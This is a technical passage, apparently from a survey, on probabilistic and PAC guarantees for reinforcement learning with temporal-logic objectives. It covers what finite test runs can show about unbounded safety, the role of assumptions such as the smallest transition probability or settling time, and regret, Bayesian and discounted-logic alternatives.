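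A cut-off also removes any reason to be careful near the end. A robot that has to avoid obstacles for 1,000 steps loses nothing by speeding towards a wall at step 999 if it hits the wall at step 1,001.

A finite horizon is therefore a good choice when the task has a natural end or deadline. For monitoring and lasting safety, it is an approximation whose quality depends on how close H is to how long the robot will be in use.

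### A policy that passes its tests

Suppose that a trained policy has to satisfy G safe, and that at every step it has a probability of 0.00001 of entering an unsafe state. The probability that it stays safe for n steps is 0.99999ⁿ:

| Steps | Probability of no violation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| infinitely many | 0 |

In a benchmark with runs of 1,000 steps, this policy scores 99%. Over 100 such runs, it has a 0.37 probability of a perfect score. Yet its satisfaction probability is 0. At five steps per second, its first violation comes after 5.6 hours on average.

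The policy is within 0.01 of optimal for the 1,000-step task, but it is as bad as possible for G safe if some other policy has no risk.

What do 100 clean runs prove? If each run fails with probability f, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. After n clean runs, the experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

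| Clean runs | Failure rate per run could still be |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The 16 clean simulated runs of Manganaris and colleagues' robot arm are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in six. (The table gives the exact value because 3/n is too rough for 16 runs.) In the Jaxolotl protocol, a perfect score for one policy on one formula would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%. Combining the 5,120 runs from all ten seeds wouldn't give a tighter limit for one policy, because each seed produces a different policy.

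The limit also applies only to runs like those in the test, with the same starting states, simulator and length. In a run of 100,000 steps, a robot may drift into places that it never reaches in the first 1,000, so a hundred runs of 1,000 steps cannot replace one long run. If the risk is the same at every step, the 100 clean runs show that the risk per step is probably below 0.00003. More clean runs would lower this limit but never bring it to zero, as G safe requires.

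### Why testing an unbounded property needs outside knowledge

Statistical model checking estimates from sample runs how likely a system is to satisfy a formula. It applies here because an environment with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and has no actions left to choose. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) explain in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that if the property has a time limit, a tester can get statistical guarantees without knowing anything about the chain. Without a time limit, the tester needs some outside information, such as the smallest transition probability p_min or the chain's graph of possible transitions.

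In their example, the property is to reach a goal. A run has entered two states, t and u, and keeps moving between them. If it can never leave, the chain's overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. If u has a rare exit to the goal, that probability is 1. However long the run has lasted, there may be an exit too rare for it to have taken yet.

Knowing that p_min is 0.01 solves the problem. Any exit would have a probability of at least 0.01, so the chance of missing it in 500 visits would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After 500 visits to both t and u, the tester can stop the run and conclude with 99% confidence that it is stuck.

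A run may pass through many sets of states that look closed for a while, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits for each new set, so that the error probabilities are at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, for a total of at most δ. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the first set needs 528 visits to each state, and each later set needs about 69 more than the one before.

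For a general LTL formula, they combine the chain with an automaton, wait until the run appears to be in a closed set, and check whether that set is accepting. Each run then gives a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability at most δ, and many runs together show whether the satisfaction probability is above or below a chosen threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the policy with the small risk, which can be modelled as a chain with two states, "safe" and "violated". If the tester knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001, then after about 460,000 consecutive steps without a violation, they can conclude with 99% confidence that no violation is possible. Without a known lower bound, they can't conclude this from any number of steps.

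Daca and colleagues tested their method mainly on models of communication protocols and distributed algorithms, and the number of states was a poor guide to difficulty. The method took 31 seconds on a model with 1,719 trillion states and a p_min of 0.5, on which the competing methods ran out of time. It took 570 seconds on a model with 10 billion states and a p_min of about 0.0000005, while an ordinary model checker that knew all the probabilities took 1.4 seconds. The method ran out of time on an artificial chain with only 41 states.

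They call knowledge of p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings, such as when chemical reaction rates are known. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the parameters needed for PAC guarantees are typically unknown. The objection seems stronger for a robot controlled by a neural network. Nobody can determine the smallest probability by inspecting such a system, and a robot with continuous states may never visit exactly the same state twice, let alone 500 times.

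### What is left of the gap

The theorems and experiments do not contradict each other when both concern success within H steps in a given environment. The theorems allow algorithms to learn such tasks, and the experiments show that they often do. None of the benchmark scores shows that an agent satisfies an unbounded safety or recurrence formula with high probability over an infinite run. A policy that does so may exist in some of these simulators, but the tests could not distinguish it from one that fails after a few hours.

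But learnability in principle doesn't explain why agents learn finite tasks so quickly. Jackermeier and Abate used only 15 million training steps in continuous environments, where the polynomial bound doesn't help. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that DiRL learned its pick-and-place tasks from fewer than 400,000 samples. Something else must make these tasks easier than the worst case, such as the structure of the environment or help from the designers.

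Some finite tasks also remain hard. If an agent with 8 actions must take one particular sequence of 20 actions to get any reward, random exploration will find that sequence about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. In *PlatoLTL*, the agent made almost no accepting visits on some simulated robot tasks until it received extra guidance.

Long tasks can also require the agent to plan far ahead. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate built a small test in which the agent must first choose between two one-way conveyor belts. Both belts pass the same early subgoals, but only one leads to the last subgoal. With methods that consider one subgoal at a time, the agent chose correctly only half the time. Most methods that consider the whole task kept high success rates even with 32 subgoals. However, such planning was much harder to learn in the original version of the test, where finding the reward takes more exploration.

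In a continuous environment where entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear, average success rates on finite tasks ranged from 44% to 93%. SemLTL, which is given the whole task, reached 67.5%, slightly less than the 70% of GenZ-LTL, which uses only the next subgoal. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate conclude that giving an agent the whole task isn't enough, because the agent still has to learn to use it.

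## What must be known about an environment to restore a guarantee?

In the mirrored environments, where the agent waits for a rare exit, a designer who knew the exit probability p could fix the number of samples in advance. Researchers have looked for facts that would allow this in every finite environment. One is the list of possible transitions, and the others are numbers, such as the smallest transition probability or the time a run takes to settle down. The number of samples may then depend on the extra fact as well as on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

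### Which transitions are possible

The transition graph lists the possible next states for each state and action, without their probabilities. In the two-room example, the agent in one room falls into an unsafe state with a tiny probability d per step, and in the other room it never does. An agent that has the graph knows which room is dangerous and can choose correctly without taking any samples.

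The graph helps with every LTL formula because end components depend only on the graph. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* that the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1 also depend only on the graph. An agent that has the graph can therefore find these states without sampling and has only the reachability problem left to learn.

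This removes the jumps in satisfaction probability that let a small model error break the guarantee. In the dangerous room, the chance of surviving forever jumps as soon as d is no longer 0, which is when a new transition appears in the graph. As long as the graph stays the same, the satisfaction probability of a fixed finite-memory policy changes continuously with the transition probabilities.

The change can still be steep. Suppose each action in the mirrored environments can lead to either the goal or the trap. In environment 1, a₁ leads to the goal with probability 0.9p and to the trap with probability 0.1p, while a₂ does the reverse. Environment 2 swaps the two actions. Both environments now have the same graph. Always taking a₁ succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, although no transition probability differs by more than 0.8p. To learn which action is better,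 the agent has to observe exits, each of which takes about 1/p samples.

Knowing the graph alone is therefore not enough to bound the number of samples. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) combines the graph with a known time horizon, which must be long enough for runs to reach their steady behaviour. The algorithm keeps a model of the environment, forms its product with the automaton, and updates the policy as it observes more transitions. The number of samples grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, the size of the automaton, 1/ε, 1/δ and the horizon. In the modified mirrored environments, the horizon must be of order 1/p, so knowing it provides the information that the graph lacks.

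### The smallest transition probability

An agent that doesn't have the graph can learn it if it knows p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. With p_min = 0.001, for example, 9,206 samples of a state and action reveal any given possible transition with probability 99.99%.

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) presents a reachability algorithm for an agent with this kind of limited information and describes how to extend it to LTL. The algorithm uses delayed Q-learning, which collects many samples before it changes an estimate. It gives lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability, so the agent can stop when the two are close enough. A longer version, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), corrects errors in the original.

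Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, also work with two bounds. Palasamudram and colleagues, who reuse the method, explain how it computes them. Suppose that m out of n samples of an action led to the state s′. The algorithm estimates the probability of this transition as

m/n − c, with c = √( ln(2/δ_P) / (2n) ),

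or as 0 if this is negative. The margin c makes the estimate cautious: the true probability is at least this large with probability 1 − δ_P or more.

For example, suppose that 600 out of 1,000 samples led to the goal and 400 to a dead end. With δ_P = 0.01, the margin is 0.051. Subtracting it gives estimates of 0.549 and 0.349, which leave a probability of 0.103 unassigned. The algorithm counts this remainder as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound, so the action's success probability lies between 0.549 and 0.651. The algorithm passes such bounds backwards from state to state, always using the best action, and stops sampling when the two bounds for the starting state differ by less than ε.

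Loops would prevent this from working. Suppose two states lead only to each other and neither is the goal. Both upper bounds start at 1, and each update copies the 1 from the other state, so neither bound falls. In an example by Palasamudram and colleagues, such a loop leaves the bounds for the starting state stuck at 0.5 and 1, however many samples the agent takes. The solution is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. If no actions lead out, the state's upper bound is 0.

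To rule out an unseen exit from a set of states, the algorithm uses p_min the same way Daca and colleagues' test for Markov chains does, but it has to sample every action in the set.

The agent can stop this algorithm at any time and still have valid bounds. But *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) points out that the method comes with no bound on the number of samples it needs. Knowing p_min may not help much with this, because even an environment without rare transitions can be slow to cross. Svoboda and colleagues give the example of a chain of states where the agent moves one state forward with probability p and otherwise returns to the start. With ten states and p = 0.1, it needs more than a billion steps on average to reach the end. In general, Asadi and colleagues bound the expected time to reach a target by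 (1/p_min)^|S|, which is exponential in the number of states |S|.

### The time until a run shows its long-run behaviour

Perez and colleagues measure the relevant time directly, using the ε-recurrence time T. Once the policy is fixed, a run eventually enters a closed set of states and keeps revisiting all of them. T is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all memoryless deterministic policies.

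The second visits show that the run can return to where it has been. This requires "twice" to mean two complete rounds, although the definition doesn't make this explicit. A run that spends two steps in A and then two in B has visited both states twice, but this doesn't show that it can get back to A.

If the policy is fixed, knowing T gives a simple way to estimate the probability that it satisfies the formula. The tester samples runs of T steps, draws the graph of the transitions in each run, and checks whether the closed set at the end satisfies the formula. The estimate can be off because a run may be too short to show its final behaviour, which happens with probability at most ε, and because the share of successful runs varies by chance. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the estimate is within 2ε of the true probability with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and T = 200, this takes 600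 runs, or 120,000 steps.

To find a good policy, Perez and colleagues use an algorithm called ω-PAC. It counts a state-action pair as known after k samples and then repeats these steps:

1. Build a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs and treats every unknown pair as leading to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy for this model.
3. Run the policy for T steps in the real environment and record the transitions.

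The optimism in step 1 makes the agent explore, because unknown pairs look attractive until it has tried them k times. The algorithm stops when every state-action pair the agent could meet within T steps is known. It chooses k so that each estimated probability is probably within ε/(|S|T) of the true one, which keeps the total error over |S| possible next states and T steps below ε. The final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

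The total number of samples is polynomial. Apart from logarithms and constants, ω-PAC has a policy that is more than 9ε from optimal for at most

|S|³ |A| T³ / ε⁴

steps, where |A| is the number of actions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid where the agent has to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. Each action moves the agent in one of two directions, with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives 71 million samples of each state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. In a second test, on a chain of states, they trained 20 times with each of several values of k and found that a small k was usually enough. They conclude that the theoretical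 value may be needlessly large.

A designer who knows p_min but not T can use another of their results,

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the grid, where p_min is 0.2, this gives about 22 billion instead of 19 billion. The bound is so high because it allows for an environment like the chain, where the agent has to make every move in a run correctly.

### The time to reach the target

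For reachability, the agent needs to know even less. Svoboda and colleagues use the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the target. Runs that never reach it count as 0 steps, so the average is always finite. If several policies are optimal, the fastest one counts. Asadi and colleagues instead average only over the runs that reach the target. For a policy that reaches it in 10% of runs, after 1,000 steps each time, the first definition gives 100 steps and the second 1,000.

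Asadi and colleagues show most simply why this number is enough. Let L be an upper bound on the expected conditional distance, and stop every run after

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 2/ε with probability at most ε/2. So at most a share ε/2 of the optimal policy's successful runs arrive after step H, and the cut-off lowers its success probability by at most ε/2. "Reach the target within H steps" is a finitary formula, which an agent can learn to within ε/2 without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Removing the cut-off can only increase the learned policy's success probability, so this policy is within ε of optimal for the original task.

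For L = 200 and ε = 0.05, the cut-off is 8,040 steps. Steier (2025) reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that learning over H steps takes about |S||A|H³/ε² runs, which is the best possible rate for general rewards.

Asadi and colleagues proved this result for games, where the time limit also affects what an opponent does. In one of their examples, an opponent who wants to keep the agent from the target can either let it through with probability 0.8 and otherwise stop it for good, or let it through with probability 0.001 per step. With a limit of 100 steps, the second option looks much better for the opponent because the agent gets through only 10% of the time, but without a limit the agent is certain to get through eventually. The limit has to exceed about 1,600 steps before the opponent's best choice is the same as in the unlimited game. Their definition of the expected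 conditional distance for games gives 1,001 here, while several simpler ways of extending it from the case without an opponent give 1 or 2, which is far too small.

Svoboda and colleagues' original algorithm for MDPs explores only states that the agent can reach with probability at least ε/(7|S|) within 6L/ε steps. It can ignore the other states because a policy with a short expected distance rarely reaches the target through them. The algorithm then plans in the resulting model, tracking the average distance the policy has left to use. It uses about |S|⁶|A|L³/ε⁶ samples in total.

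Svoboda and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using an agent that travels for about L steps before it has to choose between the target and a trap. Until it has made this journey once, it can only guess which action is right. For L = 200, any algorithm has at least a 10% chance of outputting 79 or more bad policies. They state that the bound holds even if the agent knows the graph, but this graph shows only which states can follow each other, not which action leads where, so the agent still has to guess.

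This bound grows only in proportion to L, while the number of samples the algorithm uses grows with L³. The two results show that the agent needs some information about the distance, but they leave open how many samples it needs.

Svoboda and colleagues stress that their method makes no assumptions about the environment, because the user can choose L freely. This is true, but the guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies whose expected distance is at most L. In the MDP with a choice between a 50% gamble and a wait that is certain to succeed, the wait takes about 1,000 steps on average. If the user sets L = 100, even the best allowed policy succeeds with a probability of only about 0.56, because waiting in more of its runs would push its expected distance above L. To guarantee a policy close to the true optimum, the user still has to know that L is large enough.

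### The time to settle down

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives the sharpest bounds. The paper uses the transient time B, which is the expected time before the process enters the states it will keep revisiting, maximized over all stationary deterministic policies and starting states. The agent has a generative model, a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action.

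In the original mirrored environments, every policy waits 1/p steps on average, so B = 1/p. In the two rooms, B = 1/d. The impossibility proofs make p or d as small as necessary, so they apply when B has no upper limit. If the agent knows that B is at most 1,000, then p is at least 0.001, and 1,609 samples are enough for δ = 0.1.

For reachability in general, Wagner and colleagues show that about

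B/ε²

samples of each state-action pair are enough, apart from constants and logarithms. They treat the task as a problem of long-run average reward, which Alur and colleagues had shown to be possible for reachability. An existing algorithm for average reward has a bound that depends on B and on a second quantity, which measures how much rewards vary before a run settles down. For this reward, the second quantity is never larger than B.

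No algorithm can do much better. The proof adapts an environment by Zurek and Chen. Suppose B = 200 and ε = 0.05. In a waiting state, one action leads immediately to either the target or a dead end, with equal probability. Every other action keeps the agent waiting with probability 0.995. When the wait ends, each of these other actions leads to the target with probability 0.45, except that one of them may do so with probability 0.55. To tell 0.45 from 0.55, the agent has to observe on the order of 1/ε² = 400 exits from the waiting state. Each exit takes B = 200 samples on average, so the agent needs about 80,000 samples for each action.

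For recurrence, where the agent has to visit the target infinitely often, Wagner and colleagues first look for the maximal end components, which are end components that no larger one contains. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample every state-action pair N times and draw the graph of the observed transitions.
2. Find the maximal end components of this graph.
3. Collapse each component into one state, where the agent can either leave by one of the actions that lead out or stay forever. Staying counts as success if the component contains a target state.
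4. Solve the resulting reachability problem with the same samples.

The agent doesn't need accurate probabilities inside a component. If it picks at random among the actions that keep it there, it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1.

The graph in step 1 can be wrong in two ways. First, if the agent misses a transition inside a component, the component may not appear strongly connected. The chance of this depends on p, here the smallest non-zero probability of a transition inside a maximal end component. This p is at least p_min, because rare transitions outside these components don't count.

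If the agent misses a way out, a set of states may look closed when it isn't. A bound on B limits this danger, because an agent that could leave only by very rare transitions would take longer than B to settle down. Some exits can be much rarer than 1/B, but missing them does no harm. Suppose every action in state x has a 50% chance of leaving the pair of states x and y for good and otherwise leads to y. From y, the agent returns to x, except for a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the pair. It doesn't matter whether the agent ever sees this rare exit, because the frequent exit from x already shows that the agent can't stay in the pair.

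The components are correct with probability at least

1 − |S|²|A| e^(−Np) − |S||A| e^(−N/B).

With 100 states, 4 actions, p = 0.001 and B = 200, this is 98.8% for N = 15,000. Including the final reachability problem, the algorithm needs about

1/p + B/ε²

samples of each state-action pair, again apart from constants and logarithms. According to Wagner and colleagues, this is the first near-optimal bound for recurrence with a generative model.

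The result also covers tasks with a second requirement, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often with at least a given probability. The best policy may then have to make a random choice once, at the start. Suppose that an agent can wait forever or make a move that leads to its goal or to an unsafe state with equal probability, and that it has to avoid the unsafe state with probability 0.9. It should decide at the start to make the move with probability 0.2 and otherwise wait forever. If it repeated this random choice at every time step, it would eventually make the move with probability 1.

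### Why settling time is not enough for recurrence

Wagner and colleagues use another small environment to prove that the term 1/p is unavoidable. The agent first chooses between two actions. Action a leads with equal probability to a target state, where the agent stays forever, or to a dead end. Action b leads to a different target state, t, and from there to a state u. In u, the agent can keep taking b, which returns it to t with probability β and otherwise leaves it in u.

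If β = 0, action b leads to only one visit to a target state, so a is better and succeeds with probability 1/2. If β is positive, an agent that keeps taking b returns to t infinitely often and succeeds with probability 1. A policy that starts with a with probability x is (1 − x)/2 below the optimum in the first case and x/2 below it in the second. These losses add up to 1/2, so every policy is at least 1/4 below the optimum in at least one case. The agent has to find out whether β is zero, which takes about 1/p samples if a positive β may be as small as p.

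B is at most 2 in both cases. If β is positive, the agent enters the set {t, u} at its first step and never leaves it, so it has already settled down. It may then wait 1/β steps for its next visit to t, which B doesn't count. A bound on B therefore doesn't limit the time between visits to a target when the agent can return to it only through a rare transition inside a set it never leaves. In the full proof, Wagner and colleagues combine many copies of this environment, each with many actions of which at most one leads back to the target. This shows that the agent needs on the order of 1/p samples for each state-action pair.

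The same rare transition would matter little in other tasks. If the agent had to visit a target state only once, it would succeed by taking b, whatever β is. If it were maximising its average reward, with a reward of 1 for each visit to t, overlooking a return probability of 0.001 would lower that average by only about 0.001.

### The bounds in numbers

Suppose that an environment has 100 states and 4 actions, with ε = 0.05. Let p and p_min both be 0.001, and let B, T and L all be 200. Wagner and colleagues' bound for recurrence is then 1,000 + 80,000 = 81,000 samples per state-action pair, or about 32 million in total. They also quote a bound from a 2022 paper by Voloshin, Le, Chaudhuri and Yue, who use a generative model as well. The table compares the totals, ignoring constants and logarithms:

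| Bound | Tasks | How the agent samples | Total formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | recurrence | any state and action | \|S\|\|A\|(1/p + B/ε²) | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Voloshin, Le, Chaudhuri and Yue | LTL | any state and action | \|S\|\|A\|(1/p_min + \|S\|²B/ε⁴) | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Perez and colleagues | LTL | runs from the start | \|S\|³\|A\|T³/ε⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cut-off at H = 8,040, with the rate from Steier | reachability | runs from the start | \|S\|\|A\|H⁴/(ε/2)² | 3 × 10²¹ |
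| Svoboda and colleagues | reachability | runs from the start | \|S\|⁶\|A\|L³/ε⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

A simulator that produces a million samples per second would need about half a minute to generate the number of samples in the first bound and more than 160,000 years for the third. Part of the difference comes from the accuracy ω-PAC requires, which in this environment means estimating every relevant transition probability to within 0.0000025.

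The comparison favours the generative model, however, because the agent doesn't have to travel to the state it samples. In the chain where reaching the end takes a billion steps, a generative model produces a sample from the last state immediately. A software simulator may allow this if the programmer can set its state, but a physical robot has to reach the state first. Since Perez and colleagues have no lower bound, it is unclear how much of the remaining difference a better analysis could remove.

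Setting B equal to T also favors the bound from Perez and colleagues, because T includes the time to visit all the recurring states twice, while B covers only the time until the agent first enters them. If a transition with probability 0.001 were the only way back to the target, T would be at least about 1,000 and their bound at least 125 times larger.

In other ways, the expected conditional distance is the least demanding of these numbers. It concerns only the best policies, while B and T cover all policies, including poor ones. Suppose an environment contains a side room that is useless for the task and takes a million steps to leave. Then B is at least a million, but L may still be 5. However, Svoboda and colleagues prove their result only for reachability and leave safety and general LTL formulas to future work.

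All these guarantees depend on the supplied number being correct. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that suitable values of B and p may not be available in practice. A wrong value may also produce no warning. Suppose a designer assumes B = 200 in the original mirrored environments, but p is actually one in a million. After 81,000 samples of each action in the waiting state, there is an 85% chance that the agent has seen no exit, in which case it would have to guess which action to take.

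## What can be promised when nothing is known about the environment?

A designer who knows neither p_min nor how long the environment takes to settle down can still get a guarantee, but only by accepting a weaker one or changing the objective. A weaker guarantee could be that the policy will become optimal at some unknown time. The changed objective would give less weight to the distant future.

### Guessing p_min again and again

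Palasamudram and colleagues start from an algorithm that needs p_min and replace the missing number with a series of guesses. Their method learns to reach a target in stages. In stage k it sets

p_k = ε_k = δ_k = 1/2^k,

where p_k is the guess for p_min, ε_k the accuracy it aims for and δ_k the failure probability it allows. It then acts as if the guess were right:

1. Run the simulator N_k times, mostly with the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes with random ones. End a run when it reaches the target or seems to be stuck in an end component.
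2. Build a model from all the transitions seen so far and collapse its end components.
3. Compute lower and upper bounds on the success probability and return the policy that looks best.

In early stages the guess may be too high, so the algorithm may wrongly rule out a rare transition. But the guess halves at each stage and eventually drops below p_min. From then on, if N_k is large enough, the policy of stage k is within ε_k of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k.

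Near-optimal policies eventually have to be optimal, because the algorithm returns only memoryless deterministic policies. A finite environment has finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, any policy within ε_k of the best is optimal. In the MDP with a choice between a 50% gamble and a wait that succeeds with probability 0.001 per step, the gap is 0.5. The accuracy is sufficient from stage 2 and the guess from stage 10, so optimality is guaranteed from stage 10. If the gamble succeeded with probability 0.999999, the gap would be one in a million and optimality would be guaranteed from stage 20.

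Each of these later stages can still fail, with probability at most 1/2^k for stage k. The Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. So, with probability 1, the failures eventually stop, and after that the algorithm returns only optimal policies. In the first example, the probability of any failure from stage 10 onwards is at most 1/1024 + 1/2048 + …, which is about 0.2%. The probabilities have to shrink quickly for this to work. Independent failures with probability 1/k would never stop, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

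Unlike in Le and colleagues' method, which goes through average rewards, the critical stage here depends directly on properties of the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|S||A|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator of any action's transition probabilities. For nine states, eight actions and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this puts the start of the guarantee at stage 641 at the latest. Real gaps can be much larger. If a robot in the corridor of the eight-room building only has to reach A, a memoryless deterministic policy either keeps trying to enter A or never gets there. The gap is then 1, and the guarantee starts at stage 4.

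The experiments ran ten trials on each of nine standard models, which had between 7 and 27,766 states. The success rate of the returned policy typically settled at stage 2, and at stage 7 in the slowest case. Reaching that point took 55 samples on the smallest model and 569 million on a network protocol with 1,038 states. On the largest model, the agent had seen only 4% of the states by the end. In the dining philosophers model, the agent settled on a good policy at stage 2, but the bounds needed to show that it was good began to converge only around stage 16.

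These tests provide little evidence about the guarantee itself. The theoretical N_k is "astronomically large", according to the paper's appendix. At stage 10, if runs of just ten steps mattered, the proof would require more than 10⁷⁰ samples of each relevant transition. The program instead lets N_k grow with k² and with the number of states found so far, which the proof doesn't cover. One of the nine models also can't test optimality, because its best success probability is listed as 0.

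Even with the full N_k, nobody can tell when the critical stage has come, because it depends on p_min and the gap, which are unknown. The bounds don't help, since they are valid only if the guess is. Suppose p is one in a million in the mirrored environments, where one action leads to the goal and the other to a trap. By stage 10, the program has sampled each action 20,000 times in the waiting state, and there is a 96% chance that it has seen no exit. If p_min were 1/1024, about 16,000 samples of each action would be enough to rule out an exit at this stage's confidence level. The program therefore treats the waiting state as a dead end and sets both bounds to 0, although the best success probability is 1. It is designed to stop when the bounds no longer tighten, so it could stop here.

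### Bounding the total loss

A different promise concerns the policies that the agent uses while it is learning. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the regret after K episodes as the total shortfall

R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)),

where π_k is the policy of episode k. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall R(K)/K tends to 0.

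Palasamudram and colleagues point out that sublinear regret permits infinitely many bad policies. An agent that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal in all others, has a regret of about √K after K episodes, so its average shortfall tends to 0. A regret bound is still useful because it applies after a finite number of episodes, so the user can stop once the average shortfall is small enough.

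For tasks that require reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, the algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data. In each episode it picks the most favourable of these models, computes the best policy for it, and runs that policy until the agent reaches the goal or a deadline passes. Majumdar and colleagues prove that the regret grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors. To handle LTL, they first learn the transition graph and then look for accepting end components.

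But the algorithm needs p_min as an input, and some knowledge of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a designer could compute a regret bound in advance for every environment, with episodes of limited length. The designer could then run the algorithm until the average shortfall was tiny with high probability, and return one of its policies at random. That policy's expected shortfall would be equally tiny, which would give a PAC guarantee, but the impossibility theorem rules out such a guarantee.

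The bound is also very loose. For a task with 12 states, 4 actions, p_min = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it puts the average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 2 × 10²¹ episodes, mainly because the limit on episode length grows with 1/p_min^|S|. In practice the algorithm did much better than the bound suggests, and in a gridworld it converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' PAC algorithm.

The reduction from LTL to reaching a goal also needs a correction. The method accepts a maximal end component only if it contains no state that the automaton forbids the agent to visit infinitely often. Suppose a robot can stay in room A or move freely between A and a corridor. The robot can satisfy FG A ("eventually stay in A") with probability 1, but the method rejects the maximal end component because it includes the corridor. To fix this, the method would have to search inside that component for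 smaller accepting ones.

### Intervals and prior beliefs

A best-effort guarantee, which Yang lists in the thesis as a way forward, does not fix the accuracy in advance. The agent takes as many samples as it can and then reports an interval that contains the policy's satisfaction probability with, say, 95% confidence. The interval may be useless. For example, an agent that has seen no exit in the mirrored environments can only report "between 0 and 1". If it has seen 30 exits after action a₁, all to the goal, it can report that always taking a₁ succeeds with probability at least 0.9, however small p is.

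For safety, the lower end of the interval stays at 0 however much data is collected. The data can never rule out that the patrolling robot has a tiny chance of a collision at every step, and over an unlimited run that chance would lead to a collision with probability 1.

Bayesian learning replaces the missing knowledge with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. Suppose that the designer considers the two mirrored environments equally likely, and also every value of p between 0 and 1. Averaged over p, the chance of seeing no exit in N samples is 1/(N + 1). An agent that guesses in that case picks the wrong action with probability

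1 / (2(N + 1)).

Four samples are enough to bring this down to 0.1, and 499 to bring it down to 0.001. So the designer can fix N in advance, but the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. If p is one in a million, the agent will almost always see no exit in 499 samples and be wrong roughly half the time.

Hau and Abate apply this approach to LTL. Their agent keeps a belief about the transition probabilities, which it updates on a grid by counting transitions. It plans with a tree search over states that combine the environment state, the automaton state and the belief. Because the search includes how the belief would change, the agent can weigh what it would learn from an action against the immediate benefit.

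On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to visit two goals in order and avoid a forbidden label. It succeeded in 99.4% of tests after 75 training episodes, compared with 96.8% after 125 episodes for a model-free method. On a task that required visiting two goals repeatedly, it completed 4.5 rounds per run, compared with 3.9. With the same amount of training, removing the automaton state from the search reduced success on a task with three ordered goals from 99.8% to 7.8%.

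Hau and Abate prove no bound on the number of samples. Unbounded safety is also difficult to treat in a Bayesian way. If the prior gives some weight to every transition, then every environment drawn from it has some chance, however small, of a jump into an obstacle. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying G ¬obstacle, so none is better than another. Hau and Abate's agent can still distinguish between policies because it plans with discounted rewards and a limited search depth.

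### Formulas that expire or fade

Discounting can also be part of the logic. In 2017, Littman and colleagues introduced geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each F, G and U operator expires with probability θ at every step. F_θ goal is true if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬obstacle is true if the agent meets no obstacle up to and including the step when it expires. The score of a run is the probability that the formula is true.

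Discounted LTL uses fixed weights instead of random expiry. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study it for unknown environments. If the agent first reaches the goal at step n and first meets an obstacle at step m, counting from 0, then

F_λ goal has the value λⁿ, and G_λ ¬obstacle has the value 1 − λᵐ.

A run that never reaches the goal gets 0 for the first formula, and one that never meets an obstacle gets 1 for the second. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x. "Or" takes the larger of two values, while "and" takes the smaller.

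With λ = 1 − θ, GLTL and discounted LTL give the same values for F goal and G ¬obstacle. They differ when operators are combined. For F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle, GLTL multiplies the two values because its operators expire independently, while discounted LTL takes the smaller value.

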